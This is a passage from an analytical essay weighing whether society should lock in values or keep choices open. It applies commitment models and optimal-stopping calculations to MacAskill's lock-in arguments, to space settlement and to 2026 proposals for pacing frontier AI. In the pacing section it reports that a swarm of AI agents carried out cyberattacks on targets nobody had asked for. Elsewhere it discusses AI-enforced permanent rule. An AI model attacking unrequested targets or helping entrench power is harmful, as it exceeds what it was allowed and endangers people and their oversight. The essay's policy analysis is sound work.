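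- The temptation runs in a known direction. In an extended version of the model its strength can be uncertain, but the later self is never tempted to save too much.
- There is a limit to how urgent the needs can be. If extreme needs have no limit and are common enough, complete freedom can be best.
- The probability density f(θ) doesn't fall too steeply as θ rises. If F(θ) is the probability that urgency is θ or less, then F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) must never decrease below the urgency at which the minimum takes effect. When β is 0.8, this means that a 1 per cent rise in urgency can lower the density by at most about 6 per cent.
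- The rule can only remove options. It can't pay people with mild needs to help those with urgent ones.

If the condition on probabilities fails, a minimum alone is not the best rule. The earlier self might do better by also banning some amounts above the minimum. A later self who is tempted to save a little less would then have to save a lot less, and may decide against it.

Amador and colleagues had also concluded that people whose needs are above a certain level should all face the same limit, and that none should have to waste money as a penalty for spending more. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showed that such waste can be part of the best rule, even for those with the most urgent needs. Their correction doesn't concern the result about when a simple minimum is best.

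The model also applies when the two selves are different people, because it requires only that they disagree. Amador and colleagues give the example of citizens who write a constitution for governments that will understand the country's needs better than they do but will want to spend too much. Under the same conditions, the citizens should put a ceiling on public spending and leave the rest to the government. Halac and Yared, who extended the model to circumstances that persist over time, explain that some discretion is useful because no constitution can specify in advance what to do in every situation.

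### What a minimum for values might be

In the savings example, the minimum restricts the later self only where she is tempted to save too little, since she may always save more. A minimum for values could work the same way. It is hard to predict what later people will discover about the good life, but fairly easy to predict that those with power will be tempted to keep it and to overlook people who can't resist them. The minimum could forbid killing or enslaving opponents, suppressing criticism, or giving anyone permanent control. It would leave later people free to extend protection to beings that nobody protects today.

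A minimum like this could make openness worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. If there is a 10 per cent chance that later deciders would install something worth −100, waiting is worth 0.9 × 84 − 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 60.6, so people should fix A. If a minimum ensured that bad deciders could install nothing worth less than 20, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 20 − 5 = 72.6, and people should leave the choice open.

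But the minimum might itself be a mistake. If it forbade something that the right values require, even good deciders might end up with a future worth 20 instead of 84. Each percentage point of probability of such a mistake lowers the value of waiting by about 0.6 points. Leaving the choice open is therefore better than fixing A only if the people who set the minimum can be more than 92 per cent sure of it, although they are only 60 per cent sure of A.

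They can consistently be more confident of the minimum than of A because it requires much less. A and B may differ on whether a good life needs religion, art or family and still both imply that nobody should torture dissidents. A minimum that contains only what both require is right if either of them is. Fixing that minimum still assumes that the right system is not a third one that rejects what A and B share. This is a claim to moral knowledge, but a smaller one than fixing A involves.

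It is harder to justify who gets to set the minimum. In the savings model, the earlier self is assumed to be free of temptation, but people alive today are not. The United States Constitution originally barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress end the import of slaves. Germany's 1949 constitution, written after the Nazi dictatorship, puts human dignity and the basic principles of democracy beyond amendment. Both limits bound later majorities, so the fact that a rule is hard to change doesn't show that it should be.

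One safeguard is to give a veto to people with very different values, especially those who would suffer most from a mistake. Enslaved people would not have agreed to protect the slave trade. A rule that has to pass so many vetoes will be short, as a minimum should be. However, animals and people not yet born can't take part, so others would have to speak for them. Another safeguard is to let later people change the minimum slowly, for instance by large majorities in several successive generations, or to let it lapse unless they renew it. This protects them from their ancestors' errors but gives them less protection from their own.

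The minimum would also be hard to enforce. The woman in the savings example can put £40,000 into an account that stays closed until she retires. A society can't lock in its minimum this way, because the people who would enforce it are among the later deciders. A malicious ruler would ignore the minimum unless courts, armies or AI systems refused to obey him. Whoever controlled such AI systems could also use them to enforce much more than the minimum.

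Finally, the condition that needs have a limit may not hold for moral discoveries. The savings rule can exclude claims of extreme need because the earlier self knows how urgent needs can get. But people today don't know how important an unforeseen moral truth could be, and some of the most important past changes would have looked outrageous beforehand. A Roman senator asked to name a limit that no decent successor would cross might have chosen respect for a father's power over his household. That is a good reason to restrict the minimum to what rulers may do to people who disagree with them, and to leave out any description of how people should live.

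## What if waiting also closes options?

Dixit and Pindyck's firm could keep its right to invest for as long as it liked, but a society could lose its chance to choose its values at any time, much as an employer can withdraw a job offer that has no stated deadline. The longer people deliberate, the better their choice is likely to be, but they may lose the chance to make it. A rival could take that chance away, as could a government that at first had only a few secure years in power, or whoever is responsible for keeping the choice open.

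### Rivals who won't wait

Suppose the two neighbours, each 60 per cent confident in a different system, are countries, and whichever moves first can fix its favourite for the whole world. As before, each side gets 68 by fixing its own favourite, 52 if the other gets there first, and 100 if both wait until they know which system is right. If p is the chance that the other side moves first, waiting is worth 100 − 48p, which is more than 68 as long as p is below two-thirds. Countries this unsure of their own values can therefore do better by waiting even if each thinks the other is somewhat more likely than not to move first.

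The two sides need to trust each other more if they expect to learn less by waiting. If their inquiry is right 80 per cent of the time, waiting together is worth 84, and each side should move first if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If the other side would install something worth −100, that threshold drops to about 9 per cent. One country whose leaders are certain of their values is enough to make a neighbour that doubts its own values act early.

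MacAskill describes a similar race in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), a list of practical ways to keep options open and improve the future. If the United States slowed its development of AI, China could speed up, hoping to overtake it before the Americans noticed. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither broke it. But he thinks spies would soon detect a country that sped up, so the two sides would face the same decision repeatedly and could respond to each other's moves. Political leaders also have a lot to lose from an economy that doubles in size every six months.

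He suggests that the United States could promise China a share of the benefits in return for letting it lead. He argues that a guaranteed 80 per cent of an enormous pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie. The two have the same expected value, so this should persuade only leaders who value each extra slice less than the last. A leader who wants as much of the universe as possible to follow A has no such reason to share.

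A rival can also win without attacking anyone. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that seized a large part of the solar system's resources could outgrow the rest. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, also from Forethought, MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light. If settlers could keep whatever stars they reached first, the most powerful groups at the time would end up with almost everything. Auctioning the stars instead would favour whoever was richest then. If some countries agreed to spend a century deciding what to do with the stars, a less patient country might take them in the meantime.

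### How a decade in power can become permanent

A group that can't yet secure permanent rule can still achieve it if it has enough control at each stage to reach the next. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they stay in power for ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity."

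Longer and longer terms aren't enough to keep leaders in power forever. Suppose the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each term. They have a 35 per cent chance of staying in power for ten terms, which together last a little over 10,000 years, and they will almost certainly lose it eventually. But if they halve the risk each time, to 5 per cent in the second term and 2.5 per cent in the third, they have an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. In the past the risk has often grown as a ruler aged and his allies began to plan for his death, but very long lives and obedient AI soldiers could make it shrink over time instead.

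Rulers would have ordinary reasons to take the first step. MacAskill expects rapid progress in AI to spread dangerous weapons and very persuasive new ideologies, and widespread surveillance would help governments control both. Anyone who could live for centuries would also gain more from staying in office.

Rulers might also lock in more over time, protecting only their own positions at first and fixing particular laws later. According to Forethought, even a world that committed itself to a few minimal moral norms could be drawn into fixing much more. This is a risk for any plan to bind later decision-makers to a short list of rules and otherwise leave them free.

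The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the technology to make values permanent. MacAskill thinks a group could probably reach escape velocity already, and suggests that the American founders might have done so. Their constitution has preserved liberal values for more than two centuries. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, the values could last for an extremely long time. The founders could not have known whether this would happen, and it is still unknown because it depends on who wins the race.

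### Guarding the guard

Keeping values open for a century requires an enforcer with enough power to stop every government, every company and perhaps every settlement in space from locking in their own. An ambitious government could probably defeat an enforcer that citizens can easily dismiss, but an enforcer that nobody can defeat could lock in its own values. The enforcer also has to last as long as the wait does. If it disbands too early, the race to lock in values can start again, and if it can never disband, it is itself the kind of permanent institution people wanted it to prevent.

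Plans to slow AI run into the same difficulty. A country with a long lead over its rivals could stop and start its AI development whenever safety required it. But MacAskill warns that plans with a single leader could produce one extremely powerful organisation and make autocracy more likely. Whoever built superintelligence would have to decide whose orders it followed. If AI then did nearly all the world's work, the project's governing board might gradually turn into something like a world government. Forethought lists three plans as more promising: a coalition of democracies with balanced power, a fully global project, and a leading country that spreads power among several companies and protects itself well against a takeover.

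Dividing the enforcer's power makes it harder to misuse but easier to block. If three countries must agree before the enforcer acts, a would-be tyrant in one of them can't use it alone, but a rival can stop it from acting by winning over just one of the three.

### When to stop waiting

How long people should wait depends on how fast they learn and how fast the choice slips away from them. Let the learning rate μ be the yearly chance that people who don't yet know which system is right find out. Let the hazard rate λ be the yearly chance that they lose the choice before they use it. After t years, they still have the choice with probability e^(−λt), and they know the answer with probability 1 − e^(−μt). If they have the choice but don't know the answer, they build on A, which is worth 68. Knowing the answer adds 32. Assume for now that losing the choice leads to a future worth 0 and that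 waiting costs nothing else. Waiting t years and then deciding is worth

e^(−λt)[68 + 32(1 − e^(−μt))].

At the start, each year of waiting adds about 32μ points through learning and takes away about 68λ through the hazard. Waiting pays only if the gain is larger than the loss, which means that

λ < 32μ/68.

If waiting one year isn't worthwhile, waiting longer isn't either, because each year there is less left to learn and more to lose.

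Suppose μ is 2 per cent a year, so that people have an even chance of finding out within 35 years. The rule then requires a hazard rate below about 0.94 per cent a year. That limit still allows a good deal of danger, since a society at the limit would have a 61 per cent chance of losing the choice within a century.

When waiting does pay, people should stop once another year's learning no longer makes up for another year's risk. This happens after

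t = (1/μ) × ln[32(λ + μ)/(100λ)]

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. With μ at 2 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Hazard rate per year | Best wait | Chance of losing the choice during it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 208 years | 2% | 97.5 |
| 0.1% | 95 years | 9% | 86.6 |
| 0.3% | 45 years | 13% | 76.0 |
| 0.5% | 24 years | 11% | 71.1 |
| 1% | none | 0% | 68 |

These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured either rate, and the answer changes a lot with the assumptions.

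The limit depends most on the assumption that losing the choice leaves a future worth 0, roughly the value of extinction. If that future is worth L, the limit on the hazard rate becomes 32μ/(68 − L). With μ still at 2 per cent, the limit is 1.3 per cent a year if a rival would install the wrong system, worth 20. It is 8 per cent if the rival is equally likely to install A or B, because the average of 60 is nearly as good as fixing A. If the rival would install something worth −100, it is about 0.4 per cent. People who fear extinction or a monstrous regime should therefore be much less patient than people who fear only that someone else will install their own reasonable guess.

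The calculation also assumes that people who find the answer are certain of it. If their inquiry can be right at most 80 per cent of the time, there are 16 points to gain instead of 32, and the limit falls by half, to 0.47 per cent. On the other hand, it assumes that fixing A ends the danger. If someone could still overthrow A afterwards, the case for waiting would be stronger.

The hazard may also change over time. Suppose it is 1.2 per cent a year for twenty years and 0.05 per cent after that. A society that considered only the present rate would fix A immediately and get 68. Planning to wait about 129 years would be worth 72.7, even with a 21 per cent chance of losing the choice in the first twenty. So a dangerous decade or two is a reason to hurry only if no safer period follows.

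Whether to wait depends on the ratio of the learning rate to the hazard rate, not on how high either one is. If AI made both moral inquiry and the race between rivals ten times as fast, a 95-year wait would shrink to 9.5 years and be worth the same. So slowing AI down helps in this model only if it reduces the hazard by a larger proportion than it reduces learning.

Lowering the hazard can be worth far more than waiting a little longer, but the reduction has to be large. Cutting it from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year gains only 3 points, while a further cut to 0.1 per cent gains over 15 more. An enforcer could easily lose most of that gain. Suppose it cuts the hazard from rivals from 1 to 0.1 per cent but has a 0.4 per cent chance each year of locking in its own values, with equally bad results. The total hazard is then 0.5 per cent, and waiting is worth 71.1 instead of the 86.6 possible with an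 enforcer that added no hazard of its own.

### Laws that expire

An end date is one way to limit an enforcer. MacAskill recommends that every major new law or institution lapse after a set period, such as twenty years, unless people renew it. If AI makes history move faster, that period could be measured in computation instead of years. He thinks end dates are most useful where nobody is yet wise enough to decide well, as with the rights of AI systems and the ownership of resources in space. A bad rule would then end by default, without opponents having to repeal it.

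Jefferson proposed that constitutions should lapse after nineteen years, but the United States never adopted the idea. Madison replied in 1790 that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age. He also expected violent struggles over property whenever the laws protecting it were about to expire.

Intelsat, a multilateral project founded in 1964 to build the first global network of communications satellites, is a more encouraging example. According to Forethought's essay, Intelsat's members started with interim agreements, began to negotiate permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But the members were sharing a communications service, and none of them could have used a nine-year head start to take over the others. If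 an AI project gave its leading member the same head start, that member might take over before the others could negotiate permanent terms.

Temporary powers also tend to outlast their deadlines. In 2001 the US Congress gave sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. An expiry date limits a power only if the people who vote on renewal are independent of those who hold it. A government close to becoming too powerful for anyone to check could easily renew its own mandate.

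Expiry dates suit grants of power much better than limits on power, but Jefferson's rule would end both on the same day. If a government's emergency powers lapse, the choice stays open even when nobody does anything. But the end of a ban on claiming star systems would start a race to claim them, and everyone will have spent the last few years preparing for it.

### Delaying the settlement of space

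Putting off space settlement would remove the largest prize from the race, and would sacrifice very little if the future is long. Governments could ban the use of certain quantities of space resources, or require several countries to approve each claim. They could also agree on rules that take effect later, for example once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. MacAskill suggests that new laws or treaties include a clause allowing travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for science.

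The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 provides some law to build on. It covers "the Moon and other celestial bodies", but it is unclear which private uses of their resources it forbids, and the United States currently takes a very permissive view. MacAskill thinks the relevant governments don't take proposals like his seriously because they consider rapid expansion in the next 10 to 30 years extremely unlikely. That may help, because countries are most willing to give up things they don't expect to want. He thinks someone could get such a clause into a treaty without much resistance.

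The promise would be harder to keep than to make. If a small spacecraft can carry everything needed to build an industry around another star, one launch is enough to break the ban, and nobody could catch a craft travelling at nearly light speed. Inspectors would have to watch every launch site, and later every factory in the solar system, for as long as the delay lasted. A ban is easiest to enforce while rockets are large and few organisations can build them. In the longer run, it needs the same powerful enforcer as any other way of keeping the choice open.

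### A long reflection

Toby Ord and MacAskill proposed the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what the most flourishing society would be. In terms of the stopping rule, they want to bring the hazard rate close to zero before learning. At a hazard of 0.01 per cent, a learning rate of 2 per cent would justify about two centuries of reflection. No civilisation has ever tried this. Monasteries and universities have protected small groups while they thought, but they didn't have to stop everyone else from acting.

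MacAskill has since become less attached to the word "long". In a note to his essay on viatopia, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), he points out that superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. If AI raised the learning rate from 2 to 20 per cent and left the hazard at 0.1 per cent, the best wait would fall from 95 years to 21, and its value would rise from 86.6 to 97.5.

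In a comment on that essay, Wei Dai doubts that people would learn much. They disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and he thinks the vast majority lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. He expects AI to make this worse, or at least not to improve it enough. He thinks people would first need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy, so convincing that everyone accepted it. He adds that people adopt moral views partly to gain status, and rarely discuss this because admitting it lowers their status.

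If he is right, the learning rate may be close to zero however safe the reflection is, and even a small hazard would then be a reason to stop waiting. But he probably asks too much by requiring everyone to agree, since it may be enough for most people to copy a few who reason well. His doubts also apply to today's best guess, which the same people reached by the same methods. That should lower anyone's confidence in A, though it doesn't make waiting more useful unless people find a better way to think.

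### Viatopia

Viatopia is a society on track for a nearly best future. Forethought's essay presents the long reflection as one form that viatopia might take. Another is Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals, anyone may leave, and no community may impose its ideal on another. MacAskill contrasts viatopia both with planning a perfect society and with solving urgent problems one at a time. He argues that solving problems one at a time gives no guidance on whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down so that people can become wiser first.

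MacAskill also defines viatopia precisely, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. He places that outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so about one possible future in ten thousand would be better than it.

This definition of viatopia doesn't require openness, although "preserving optionality" is on MacAskill's provisional list of features. If 100 is the best feasible outcome in the A/B example, a society that fixes A today is worth 68 and qualifies, and it would still qualify if A had only a 37.5 per cent chance of being right. But the real choice is among more than two systems, and someone who thinks hundreds are plausible will give any single guess a much lower score. Openness therefore matters to viatopia because good futures are hard to identify.

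David Mathers, another commenter, asks why people who are bad at imagining utopia should be any better at imagining viatopia. MacAskill's essay contains a partial answer. Travellers lost in the wilderness may not know where to go, but they know to climb to higher ground and look around. The analogy supports pursuing things like scientific knowledge and a low risk of catastrophe, which are useful for nearly any destination. It gives weaker support for arranging debate "so that better arguments and ideas win out over time", because people with different values disagree about which arguments are better.

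Mathers also notices that the essay doesn't mention the concentration of wealth or power, which is surprising because somebody has to provide the stability it lists. A commenter called Simon proposes competitive markets, with taxes on harmful side effects, as a form of viatopia. Ord replies that, in economic theory, such markets are guaranteed only to leave no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. In principle, that could describe a world with one very happy person and eight billion miserable ones. Simon agrees that his proposal needs redistribution, which requires someone to decide how much.

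So viatopia is a useful description of what to aim for, but it doesn't reduce the hazard rate until somebody builds the institutions. A third commenter, Tristan Katz, thinks the priority should be delaying superintelligence until people can make it safe.

### Has anyone managed to slow AI down?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the companies building the most advanced AI, including his own, slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI systems were starting to help build their successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside each company, companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states as far as possible. He thought that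 even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to make AI safer.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within days. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes him as saying that pacing does not mean stopping, and that companies don't need to wait for new laws before they begin. He thought they would need the government's help mainly with international coordination.

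By early December the companies had gained weeks of extra time. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but asks for a law that would include a speed limit on using AI to improve AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve AI. The law he proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Anthropic has also moved over 100 staff to safety work and put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei calls that delay "very substantial" (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

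Mowshowitz's weekly news round-up, *AI #197*, reports that outside evaluators have started work at Anthropic and that OpenAI has agreed to some form of the same arrangement. It also names GPT 6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, so new systems are still arriving. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

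Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary wait of 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who should stop but offers to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. For the sake of argument, he assumes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Anthropic's models. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. If Congress passed the law, six waits of 60 to 90 days might add 12 to 18 months, which is close to that goal.

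Even two years would give people little time to learn about values. With a learning rate of 2 per cent and no hazard, that learning would be worth 1.3 points in the A/B example. A slower pace is valuable mainly because it could make later years safer, which is also why the companies say they want it. Amodei does mention that it would leave more time for public deliberation. If two years of safety work reduced the hazard from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent a year, that reduction would be worth more than ten times as much as the learning.

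Rivalry makes it hard to gain even that much. Anthropic aims to lead the field so that other companies feel pressure to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic makes the others race too by racing to stay in front. Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep advanced chips from China and protect American models from theft.

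The danger of China overtaking the United States may be smaller than it looks, because Chinese AI companies learn so much from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if its companies couldn't follow American ones so closely. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies couldn't learn from roughly the latest six months of models, and the gap might hardly change. But the American companies would keep improving their models in private, so this delay wouldn't slow AI itself. Limits on computing power, or on using AI for research, would slow it, and ChinaTalk expects them to use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. On these estimates, the United States could perhaps slow down by several months on its own,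 but a two-year delay would probably need China's agreement.
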